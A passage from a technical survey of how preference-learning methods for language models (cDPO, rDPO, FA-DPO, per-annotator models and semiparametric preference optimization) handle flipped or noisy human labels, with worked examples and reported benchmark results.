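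They also prove a bound on rDPO's estimation error for log-linear language models. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. Keeping the same bound therefore takes about 1.6 times as many labels at ε = 0.1 as with no flips, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

### Tests on language models

Enough random flips harm training. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a model's win rate by 30%. The early evidence on remedies was mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2024 that rDPO outperformed both plain DPO and cDPO on movie-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. They also mention that Wang and colleagues found the smoothed loss better than the plain one for training reward models on noisy data.

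Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared the methods again in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They fine-tuned Meta's open language model Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and to hold dialogues. Before training, they swapped the two responses in a random 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs, and they gave cDPO and rDPO the true swap rate as ε. They used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's outputs with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts per task. Their score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score below 1 means that a model lost to plain DPO more often than it won.

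| Method | Summaries, 20% / 30% / 40% flipped | Dialogue, 20% / 30% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.91 |
| rDPO | 1.33 / 1.41 / 1.41 | 1.25 / 1.33 / 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 / 1.52 / 1.37 | 1.40 / 1.44 / 1.24 |

cDPO lost to plain DPO in all six conditions and rDPO beat it in all six. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, for instance, rDPO won 45% of comparisons, lost about 13% and tied the rest. This is what the fitted gaps would lead one to expect, but the result comes from a single random seed, and Qu and colleagues were testing a method of their own, which outscored cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO in every condition.

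Part of the pattern may also come from using the same DPO coefficient, β = 0.1, for all the methods. In DPO a reward gap is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so with β fixed, a loss that favors wider gaps also moves the language model further from its starting point. rDPO may have gained partly because it moved the model further, and cDPO may have lost partly because it moved it less. Retuning β for each loss would show how much of the advantage comes from handling the flips.

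Dr. DPO doesn't use a flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced it after finding that plain DPO performs poorly with flipped labels. An extra parameter, β′, controls how much each pair counts in training, and Qu and colleagues left it at its default of 1. Dr. DPO still scored higher than rDPO in five of the six conditions, even though rDPO used the exact flip rate. Another simple variant, which multiplies each label's loss by σ(u), beat rDPO in four of the six. Like the flip likelihood, this variant gives less weight to labels that contradict a wide gap. Qu and colleagues didn't test the flip likelihood itself, the loss with the strongest argument behind it.

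*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids having to know ε, by using a loss ℓ for which ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is a constant K, such as ℓ(u) = σ(−u). With flips, the average loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u), which equals (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) + εK. The flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same rewards minimize it whatever ε is. As ε approaches one half, the loss from the flip likelihood approaches σ(−u), apart from scale and a constant.

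A drawback of the σ(−u) loss is that the size of the gap no longer shows how strongly annotators agree. On a single pair, the average loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether 55% or 95% of annotators prefer the first response. Nishimori and colleagues accept this because they prove that a reward which ranks responses correctly is enough to improve a language model over its starting point. Using the rewards to predict how often annotators will agree requires one of the other losses.

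None of these experiments can show that human errors occur at a constant rate. Qu and colleagues added the flips themselves, at the same rate for every pair, to human labels that already contained errors with an unknown pattern. Their results show which losses are robust to constant flips, but the case for assuming such flips in real data still depends on whether annotators slip as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

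Even a simple bias violates the assumption that every pair has the same flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues describe an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. In their numerical example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and those labels are never flipped. Half of the labels on the other 20% are flipped. They prove that, for the training loss as a whole, such one-sided flips are equivalent to a constant rate, here 0.1. However, that rate is an average over the dataset, and no individual pair has a 0.1 chance of being flipped. Xu and colleagues object to the constant rate on similar grounds, arguing that there is no good reason to think an annotator's chance of error is unrelated to what they are reading.

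## The view that the flip rate should vary from pair to pair

An annotator may well prefer a long, confident, wrong answer to a short correct one, even though the difference in quality is large. Neither plain Bradley–Terry nor a version with a constant flip rate can represent this kind of error, because both assign the same error rate to all pairs with the same reward gap.

Suppose that, at a gap of 3, annotators mislabel 9% of short pairs and 30% of long ones. Plain Bradley–Terry predicts 4.7% for both, and adding a constant flip rate ε of 0.05 predicts 9.3% for both. Flip rates of about 0.05 for short pairs and 0.28 for long ones match both figures.

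### Evidence that content misleads annotators

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse tracking to record which parts of a prompt and its two responses annotators read. Agreement between annotators was lower when reading paths and times were longer, but higher when annotators re-read more. The first result fits the view that difficult text causes errors, but annotators may also read for longer when the two responses are close in quality, and Bradley–Terry already predicts disagreement on such pairs. Better evidence would come from comparing pairs with the same quality gap but different content, which requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the labels.

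*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close. It paired outputs of higher and lower quality on legal tasks, and found that the better output was usually also longer. It then regenerated the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning annotators to judge again. It estimates that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. It cautions that this need not be bias, since good legal work often covers edge cases and so takes more words.

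In medicine, the link between length and quality looks weaker. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on safety-critical qualities. Bradley–Terry preference was negatively associated with those qualities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests two mechanisms: annotators short of time may rely on superficial features, and they may judge responses with mixed strengths by whichever quality is most salient.

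Estimates of the overall amount of noise are less informative. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that labels on complex or ambiguous prompts are wrong more often. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all three labeled by people. But a flagged label may be an ordinary error on a close pair, so these percentages don't show how often annotators misjudge pairs with wide gaps.

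### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu and colleagues based a training method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), on this view. They keep the two stages of the constant-rate model but replace the constant flip rate with ε(x), where x is the prompt and both responses. This is the chance that something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, reverses the annotator's choice.

The loss for one label is the flip likelihood with a separate rate for each pair:

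−log(ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))σ(u)),

where u is again the reward gap in the direction of the recorded label. A logistic regression supplies the flip rate,

ε(x) = σ(w·h(x) + w₀),

where h(x) is a list of features and training adjusts the weights w and w₀. The features come in three pairs, each made up of an average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them.

- Length, because longer responses are more tiring to judge.
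- Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, because people tend to find such text harder to follow.
- The implicit reward from DPO. The absolute difference here is the estimated size of the reward gap, which Xu and colleagues call the reward margin.

Swapping the two responses changes none of these features. As written, the perplexity feature uses the log-probability of the whole response without dividing by its length, so it partly measures length.

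The gradient weight has the same form as with a constant ε, but ε(x) can exceed one half. At a fitted gap of 0, the weight is (1 − 2ε(x))/2. This is 0.4 for a flip rate of 0.1, zero for 0.5, where the label has no effect, and −0.4 for 0.9. With a negative weight, training raises the reward of the response that the annotator rejected relative to the one they chose. Neither cDPO nor rDPO can reverse labels selectively.

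Xu and colleagues describe a flip rate of 0.5 as a sign of inherent ambiguity and welcome the removal of such "low-margin" pairs. This confuses a near tie, whose label is still informative, with a flip rate of 0.5, which makes a label uninformative however large the reward gap. In a two-stage model, the first stage should account for ambiguity between the responses.

Training has to estimate the rewards and the flip rates together, and it does so by alternating.

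1. Train the language model with plain DPO for a while. This is the warm-up. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so the early rewards should be a fair guide to which labels look wrong.
2. Take a batch of pairs, hold the language model fixed and update the weights of the flip model.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the language model with the FA-DPO loss.
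4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on further batches.

In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how many updates each model received in turn.

### Tests with simulated and existing errors

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and HH_Golden, a set of dialogues in which the chosen and rejected responses are far apart. To simulate errors that depend on content, they took a randomly initialized logistic model of the same kind as the flip model and adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8. They then reversed the labels of only those pairs.

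The features therefore fully determined which labels were flipped. Pairs of one kind always had the wrong label, and all other pairs kept their original label. In these runs, Xu and colleagues gave the fitted flip model only the length features so that it would not match the simulation exactly. For UltraFeedback, they also removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs.

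The table gives accuracy on clean UltraFeedback test pairs for Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden, while plain DPO reached 58.6%. Larger models gave similar results. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with plain DPO.

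Plain DPO seems to have learned the simulated rule along with the preferences. If it reproduced the reversed labels on every affected kind of pair, and the test set contained the same share of such pairs, a 40% flip rate would lower its accuracy to about 60% on HH_Golden and 54% on UltraFeedback. The observed accuracies are close to these figures. Assuming a constant flip rate can't correct this error, because the correct response doesn't have a majority of the labels on the affected pairs.

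The same design made the flips unusually easy to detect. Real annotators probably don't get every long pair wrong and every short pair right, and a flip rate of 0.3 on long pairs would be much harder to detect. The experiment shows that a flip model can find a sharp, systematic pattern when it has the relevant feature, but not that such patterns exist in human labels.

The gains were also smaller when measured on the text the models wrote. Xu and colleagues asked another language model to compare each trained model's responses with those of the model it started from. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO won 69.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, compared with 67.1% for cDPO and 64.4% for plain DPO. On HH_Golden the difference remained large, with 78.6% for FA-DPO and 26.9% for plain DPO.

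The run with no added flips is the most relevant to real data. Xu and colleagues kept all the training pairs and used all the features, and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%. The improvement is probably real, because the test set has about 1,400 pairs, which gives each figure a sampling error of roughly 1.2 percentage points. The win rate did not improve. It was 66.9% for FA-DPO and 67.0% for plain DPO.

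Even the improvement in accuracy may not come from varying the flip rate. The comparison leaves out the flip likelihood with a constant ε, which also gives little weight to labels that contradict a wide gap. Adding that baseline would show how much the features contribute.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on the features of a pair, and measures how far the estimated parameters are from the true ones. When the features follow a normal distribution, feature-dependent flips do no more harm than random ones, and the estimates still point in the right direction. When the features are skewed, feature-dependent flips do more harm. The relative error of a method based on Copas's constant contamination rate reached 0.85, compared with 0.63 under random flips, and the direction of its estimates was also less accurate. An error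 in direction is worse than an error in scale because it can change which response the model ranks higher.

### What the theorems assume

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about FA-DPO. The first, a consistency result, shows that with unlimited data, minimizing the FA-DPO loss on flipped labels gives the same answer as minimizing the plain loss on clean labels. In the proof, they write the flips as a 2 × 2 matrix that turns clean choice probabilities into noisy ones. The matrix is invertible whenever ε(x) is not exactly one half. They assume that the flip rate of every pair is known and that the rewards are flexible enough to fit the clean probabilities. The second assumption is the same condition under which the flip likelihood works with a constant rate.

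The second theorem concerns the flip model. If the choice probabilities are already correct, gradient descent brings the estimated weights w toward their true values, and the squared distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The proof requires features that are not redundant, starting weights close enough to the true values, and choice probabilities that stay at least a minimum distance from one half. The last condition is needed because flips do not change the label probabilities at a tie. Xu and colleagues made this condition easier to meet by removing close pairs from UltraFeedback in the noisy runs.

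The first theorem recovers the preferences from known flip rates, and the second recovers the flip rates from known preferences. Training starts with neither known, so the two theorems together don't guarantee that it will recover both. Errors in the early rewards can cause the flip model to reverse correct labels and so reinforce those errors. Two opposite solutions also fit equally well, because replacing every choice probability p with 1 − p and every flip rate ε(x) with 1 − ε(x) leaves all the predicted labels unchanged.

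The warm-up steers training toward the solution in which most labels are right, which may explain why it helped so much. A later section discusses whether one label per pair contains enough information to separate flips from rewards.

### The reward gap as a flip feature

Length and perplexity let pairs with the same gap have different error rates. Adding the absolute reward gap as a feature does something else, because it changes the link function itself. If ε depends only on |Δ|, the probability of preferring the first response is

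ε(|Δ|) + (1 − 2ε(|Δ|))σ(Δ),

which is simply another curve in Δ.

If the flip rate is ε = σ(−1 − |Δ|), flips become rarer as the gap widens. The better response then wins 67.6% of the time at a gap of 1, 84.5% at a gap of 2 and 97.6% at a gap of 4, compared with 73.1%, 88.1% and 98.2% under Bradley–Terry without flips. These figures look much like those of a Bradley–Terry model with no flips and somewhat smaller rewards, and for one particular flip function the match is exact.

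The logistic regression does not force flips to become rarer as the reward gap |Δ| grows. With ε = σ(−3 + 0.5|Δ|), the better response wins 79% of the time at a gap of 2, 72% at a gap of 4 and only 50% at a gap of 6. Fitting a reward model with such a curve would turn strong agreement among annotators into a moderate gap. Developers who include |Δ| as a feature should therefore plot the better response's win rate against the gap and check that it keeps rising.

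*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the gap to judge individual labels. It keeps the sign of the fitted gap, which shows whether the current language model agrees with the recorded label. Labels with strong agreement count as clean, those with strong disagreement count as flipped, and those with a gap near the running average are more likely to count as ties. Training then mixes three losses, which reinforce the label, reverse it or pull the gap toward zero. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method's average win rate against plain DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

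Cho and colleagues say that the weights in this mixture are not calibrated probabilities from a full model of the data. A flip rate is the probability that a pair's label is wrong before anyone has seen the label, whereas each weight is a guess about whether one observed label is right, based on the model's current predictions. The weights may make training more robust, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often annotators err.

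### A noise variance for each response

Difficulty can also enter the model as extra noise in how annotators perceive a response. In the Gaussian reward model that Fang and colleagues study, every response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first response is

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

A language model with two output layers can predict both the mean and the standard deviation of each response's quality. If the means differ by 3 and both standard deviations are 1, annotators choose the better response 98% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the pair is harder to judge, and annotators choose the better response 76% of the time, even though the difference in quality is the same.

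This is a good description of a response whose merits are hard to see. In the earlier example of such a response, Bradley–Terry ranked B first although most annotators preferred A. The Gaussian model can match the percentages for all three pairs and rank A first if B and C have a standard deviation of 1, A has one of about 6.8, and A's mean exceeds B's by 0.43 and C's by 2.09. With so many adjustable numbers, an exact fit to three percentages is weak evidence for the model, but the fitted ranking does agree with the majority preferences.

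A single pair doesn't provide enough information to distinguish a wide gap with a lot of noise from a narrow gap with little. Comparisons with other responses help, because a noisy response produces uncertain labels in every comparison. Preferences don't determine the common scale, so Fang and colleagues add labels that compare each response with fixed thresholds.

The Gaussian model has two limits that a flip rate avoids. The response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the model can't represent a pair that misleads most annotators unless it gives the worse response the higher mean. For any fixed standard deviations, the model's error rate also approaches zero as the means move apart, even though annotators still sometimes click the wrong response by accident.

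### A parameter for each annotator

Sometimes the source of the variation is the person and not the text. Datasets that record who gave each label allow a separate parameter for each annotator. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two forms. In the first, each annotator k has a constant flip rate ε_k. In the second, a multiplier α_k changes how strongly the annotator responds to the gap:

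σ(α_kΔ).

An annotator with ε_k = 0.1 clicks the wrong button on one pair in ten. An annotator with a small positive α_k is worse at telling responses apart but still gets obvious pairs right. The table compares one annotator of each kind, with α_k set to 0.71 so that both make the same share of errors at a gap of 2.

| Reward gap | Error rate with ε_k = 0.1 | Error rate with α_k = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
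| 0.5 | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.3% |

Close pairs can hardly distinguish the two annotators, but at a gap of 8 the careless one makes about 30 times as many errors.

Both forms can represent an annotator who always answers at random (ε_k = 0.5 or α_k = 0) and one whose labels are systematically reversed (ε_k = 1 or α_k = −1). Hosseini and colleagues chose the multiplier for their method, which learns each annotator's α_k together with a shared reward model for simulated robots. On one robot-arm task with four simulated annotators, one of them reversed, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, while standard training almost never did.

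They also compared the two forms on a walking task with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed. The multiplier version earned a return of about 950, while the flip version learned more slowly and leveled off at about 850. The result is little evidence of which form describes people better, because both forms can represent every type of simulated annotator exactly. The training procedure seems to matter more, since a multiplier version without an extra weighting step that suppresses random annotators leveled off at about 550, below the flip version.

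Another simulation included an annotator who gave reversed labels only some of the time. The fitted multiplier for this annotator was near zero or slightly positive. The multiplier form therefore represents occasional flips as weaker sensitivity to the gap, and would predict too few errors on easy pairs.

Negative multipliers bring back the problem of two opposite solutions, because changing the sign of every reward and every α_k leaves all the choice probabilities the same. Hosseini and colleagues start all rewards at zero so that the first updates follow the majority of annotators. Training found the right solution in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, but never with one reliable annotator and three reversed. They also prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the labels determine the rewards and multipliers, apart from shifts, scale and this change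 of sign. The theorem doesn't apply to their robot experiments, as they acknowledge, because each annotator labeled different pairs.

### Which errors each model can describe

The four forms suit different kinds of error. The table assumes that the model contains no other source of noise beyond the basic choice.

| Pattern in the labels | Flip rate per pair | Variance per response | Flip rate per annotator | Multiplier per annotator |
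|---|---|---|---|---|
| More errors on difficult pairs than on plain ones with the same quality gap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One annotator slips equally often on easy and close pairs | No | No | Yes | No |
| One annotator needs a wider gap to see a difference | No | No | No | Yes |
| Most annotators misjudge one kind of pair but not others | Yes, if ε(x) exceeds 0.5 | No | No | No |

A preference for long answers fits none of them well, because it lowers the error rate when the longer response is better and raises it when the longer response is worse. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response without reading 30% of the time and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry. With a gap of 2, the error rate falls from 11.9% to 8.3% if the longer response is better, and rises to 38.3% if it is worse. FA-DPO's length features include only the average length and the absolute difference, which are the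 same in both cases, so the two pairs receive the same flip rate unless another feature separates them.

Qu and colleagues describe a more general model with two flip rates for each pair. Let η be the probability that the annotator's original choice is the first response. If ε₁ is the chance of reversing a choice of the first response and ε₀ the chance of reversing a choice of the second, the first response receives the label with probability

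(1 − ε₁)η + ε₀(1 − η).

(Their printed equation swaps the two rates, but their definitions imply this form.) When the first response is longer, setting ε₁ = 0 and ε₀ = 0.3 exactly reproduces the annotator described above.

This approach adds a second unknown rate for every pair and requires a judgment about what counts as an error. A developer who corrects for ε₀ removes the advantage that length gave the first response. If annotators chose the longer answer because it covered more of what they had asked for, the correction removes a real preference along with the bias. The developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the advantage came from bias or from a real preference.

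## The view that the shape of the curve should be learned

As the previous section showed, a flip rate that depends only on the size of the reward gap turns the logistic curve into another curve. Developers who only want good rewards may therefore not need to separate logistic noise from flips. They can estimate the shape of the curve and the rewards together from the labels.

Let F be this unknown link function, so that annotators prefer the first response with probability F(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. The only assumption is that F increases with Δ. The logistic curve, Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic with a constant flip rate are all special cases. F can also give a larger share of correct labels than the logistic at a given gap, whereas adding flips to the logistic can only reduce that share.

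### Rewards at a fixed distance from the reference model

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains a language model on comparisons without assuming a link function. He seeks the policy (the model's probability of giving each response to a prompt) with the highest average reward within a fixed limit on divergence from the reference model. If the divergence is Kullback–Leibler, as in DPO, the best policy still multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, but β is now the value that makes the divergence equal the limit.

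If the divergence budget is fixed, the unit of reward does not matter. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their reward gap is 2. With β = 1, the policy chooses the better response 88% of the time, at a divergence of 0.33. If the fitted gap were 4, keeping the divergence at 0.33 would require β = 2, and the policy would be the same. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the policy either. The rewards therefore need to be correct only up to a positive factor and a shift for each prompt, though the factor matters when developers fix β instead.

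As in DPO, the reward gap is the difference between two implicit rewards, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Kallus divides this difference by β and calls the result the index, t. Annotators prefer the first response with probability F(βt), and since F is unknown, β becomes part of the unknown curve. Statisticians call this a single-index model because the prompt and both responses affect the label only through one number. DPO is the special case in which the curve is σ(βt) with β chosen in advance.

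### Why three responses fix the spacing

An unknown curve seems to leave too much freedom, because we could replace every gap by its cube and stretch the curve to match without changing the prediction for any pair. A gap of 8 would then have the probability that a gap of 2 had before.

But reward gaps have to add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. The cubes of these gaps are 1, 1 and 8, and no three rewards can have those gaps, because 1 + 1 is not 8. Kallus uses this fact to prove an identification theorem.

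1. Suppose two policies with indices t and t* both fit the choice probabilities exactly, each with its own increasing curve. Then t* = m(t) for some function m that never decreases.
2. Take three responses to one prompt. If t is u for the first pair and v for the second, it is u + v for the outer pair.
3. The values of t* must add up too, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). This is Cauchy's functional equation.
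4. If the comparisons cover enough combinations of u and v, the only solutions that never decrease are m(u) = au, with a ≥ 0. The two indices are therefore proportional.

The curve can be estimated from the labels. For example, suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry with a constant flip rate of 0.1, and each response in a series beats the next 68.5% of the time. Equal win rates imply equal reward gaps whatever the curve's shape, so one step in the series can serve as the unit of reward. The win rates between responses two or more steps apart then give the curve's values at larger gaps.

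| Steps apart | Labels for the better response | Gap that plain Bradley–Terry would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 2.14 |

Plain Bradley–Terry can't fit this ladder, because the model requires five gaps of 0.78 to add up to 3.9. A learned curve can fit it by leveling off near 90%. The flat part of the curve is still hard to use, because telling the 89.8% share at six steps apart from 89.5% would take tens of thousands of labels.

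The theorem requires at least three possible responses per prompt. For every gap within the policy's range and every sufficiently small gap, some triple of responses must have the two gaps next to each other, and all three pairs in that triple must be possible comparisons. Every pair is possible if both responses are sampled independently from the same language model. Always pairing a "good" generator with a "bad" one may rule out some pairs, because two responses from the same generator are never compared.

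Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, proved the classical result of this kind. As Ryan (2015) explains in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, the theorem gives conditions under which utilities exist whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. One condition is that the set of options is rich enough. The other, the quadruple condition, is that A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when A beats C at least as often as B beats D. In terms of rewards, both comparisons are equivalent to r_A + r_D ≥ r_B + r_C. Debreu's theorem in this form shows that suitable utilities exist, while Kallus assumes that they exist and shows that the comparisons determine them up to scale.

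The quadruple condition also provides a test that doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Ryan notes that it implies a simpler rule: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The earlier example of a response whose advantages are hard to notice breaks this rule. A usually beat B, and B beat C 88% of the time, but A beat C only 62% of the time, so no increasing curve can fit those rates.

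### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus adapts three estimators from econometrics, where researchers have studied binary choice with an unknown link since the 1970s and 1980s.

Profiled SPO (PSPO) fits a curve that never decreases. For each candidate policy, it finds the curve that makes the labels most probable, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It fits each curve by sorting the comparisons by index and averaging neighboring labels wherever the estimated probability would otherwise fall. When the policy is a neural network, training alternates between refitting the curve and adjusting the policy. Kallus proves that the exact version of PSPO converges to the best policy as the data grows without limit, but he doesn't show how fast, and he warns that the loss may not change smoothly with the policy.

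Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) instead estimates the curve by regression. At each value of the index, it estimates the share of labels that favor the first response among comparisons with similar values, and this share replaces σ in the likelihood. When computing a comparison's loss, OSPO leaves that comparison out of the estimate so that its label can't help predict itself. Errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only to second order, roughly in proportion to their square. Reversing the sign of every index doesn't change the fit, so a final step checks that a higher index goes with more labels for the first response.

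Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating a curve by ranking pairs of pairs. If the first response won one comparison and lost another, the index should usually be higher in the comparison that it won. RSPO chooses the policy that gets this order right most often. Because that count changes in jumps, Kallus replaces it in practice with a smooth loss. Let sᵢ be the index of comparison i in the direction of its label. DPO with β = 1 adds up log(1 + e^(−sᵢ)) over single comparisons, while the smooth version of RSPO adds up

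log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

over pairs of comparisons. This version assumes that the curve is symmetric, so that swapping the responses only swaps their probabilities. It also uses a logistic function again, and the theorem for exact ranking doesn't cover it.

After any of these methods, the developer adjusts β on a set of prompts until the policy meets the divergence budget. This step needs no further labels.

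All the guarantees assume that the language model can represent the best policy. If it cannot, each method may produce a different approximation, and Kallus leaves the size of the resulting error to future work.

### Tests with simulated curves

To test the methods, Kallus generated labels from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves,

F(Δ) = 0.5σ(4(Δ − s)) + 0.5σ(4(Δ + s)).

The curve is logistic when the shift s is 0. The table shows how much it differs from the logistic curve at s = 1.5, the largest shift in his synthetic experiment.

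| Reward gap | Correct labels, s = 0 | Correct labels, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

In the synthetic experiment, a small neural network chose among 10 responses based on 20 numbers describing the prompt. Each run trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s increased, DPO's average reward at a divergence of 0.2 fell. RSPO resisted small shifts better, but its reward also fell, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. PSPO's reward was lower than OSPO's but stayed almost level. OSPO did best at every shift, including s = 0, so in this setting learning the curve did not reduce the reward even when the logistic was correct.

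The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and prompts from UltraFeedback. Kallus sampled two responses for each of 5,000 prompts and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true rewards. He rescaled the reward gaps to a variance of 1 and drew labels from the same family of curves. He compared average rewards at a divergence of 0.5 over four repetitions. The methods performed similarly with logistic labels, and DPO again got worse as the shift grew. Here RSPO was the most stable alternative, while PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because the experiment is small.

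A larger shift also adds a lot of noise. If the rescaled gaps followed a normal distribution, moving from s = 0 to s = 1.5 would raise the share of wrong labels from about 13% to more than 40%. Some decline is therefore likely for any method, so comparing methods at the same shift is more informative than looking at how much any one of them declines.

The simulated curves also differ from the ones that motivate a constant flip rate. If the labels at s = 1.5 are treated as labels from the logistic curve at s = 0 with some flipped, the flip rate is about 49% at a gap of 0.5, 44% at a gap of 1 and 6% at a gap of 2. Accidental clicks would instead flip labels at the same rate at every gap. The theory covers an increasing curve with an error floor, but neither experiment tests one. The experiments also don't show how far human labels depart from the logistic curve, because every label came from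 a formula.

### Asking only for the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. The right order is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

They propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. The exact shape of F doesn't matter for ranking responses to the same prompt, because as long as F is increasing, a better response has a higher chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent.

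Sun and colleagues drew 500 responses per prompt and measured how much the selected response improved on the base model. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their advantage grew as more labels were wrong. This doesn't show that learning the curve helps. The labels came from the logistic curve, so the classifiers' advantage must have another source, such as easier training.

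The formal guarantee for order consistency is also narrow, because it applies only to a model that agrees with more than 85% of labels on new data. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even the true ordering agrees with only 70% of them, so no model can meet the condition.

Learning the order of rewards but not the size of the gaps between them can lower the average true reward when training changes the whole policy. Suppose a reference model gives three responses equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1.8 and 2. With a divergence budget of about 0.21, the best policy gives them probabilities of 7%, 42% and 51%, for an average reward of 1.78. Scores of 0, 0.2 and 2 keep the same order, but training on them with the same budget gives probabilities of 16%, 19% and 65%, and the average true reward falls to 1.63. Too much of the budget goes to making a response less likely when it is nearly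 as good as the best one. Kallus's requirement that gaps be correct up to a common factor rules out this mistake.

### Errors that depend on more than the gap

A learned curve still assigns one error rate to each gap, so it fails when length or style changes the flip rate. In the example from the previous section, annotators mislabeled 9% of short pairs and 30% of long pairs at a gap of 3. If the curve were learned mainly from short pairs, a long pair with a gap of 3 would look like a short pair with a gap of about 1. A more flexible curve can't correct this, because it still doesn't account for the length of the responses.

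Some biases are harmful because they fit the single-index model perfectly. If annotators give every extra sentence the same bonus, the choice probabilities still depend on one number per response, and the reward model will learn that number, which is the sum of quality and the length bonus.

Experiments on human choice give other reasons for doubt. Ryan points out that people rarely choose a lottery that is transparently worse than the alternative in every respect, even though models based only on utility differences predict frequent errors when the difference is small. Similarly, when two responses differ only by one obvious spelling mistake, almost every annotator may label the pair correctly even though the difference in quality is slight.

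Kallus considers a weaker assumption that lets the curve vary from pair to pair, as long as each curve passes through one half at a gap of zero. Flip rates that depend on content satisfy this assumption if they stay below one half. But a 70% majority on one pair and a 60% majority on another then no longer show which gap is wider. The labels show only which response in each pair is better, and he doubts that they can determine rewards up to scale except in simple models, such as those where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Ranking pairs of pairs is also no longer justified, because it relies on comparing the sizes of different gaps.

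Even where the curve depends only on the gap, its shape doesn't explain the errors. Suppose 10% of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else, and all annotators otherwise follow Bradley–Terry. The first response then receives the label with probability

0.9σ(Δ) + 0.1σ(−Δ) = 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ).

With a constant flip rate of 0.1, the curve levels off at 90%. A developer who sees this can't tell whether one label in ten is an accident or one annotator in ten sincerely disagrees. Both explanations lead to the same fitted policy, but the developer might want to ignore accidents and still take the minority's preferences into account.

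## When a flip rate only rescales the reward

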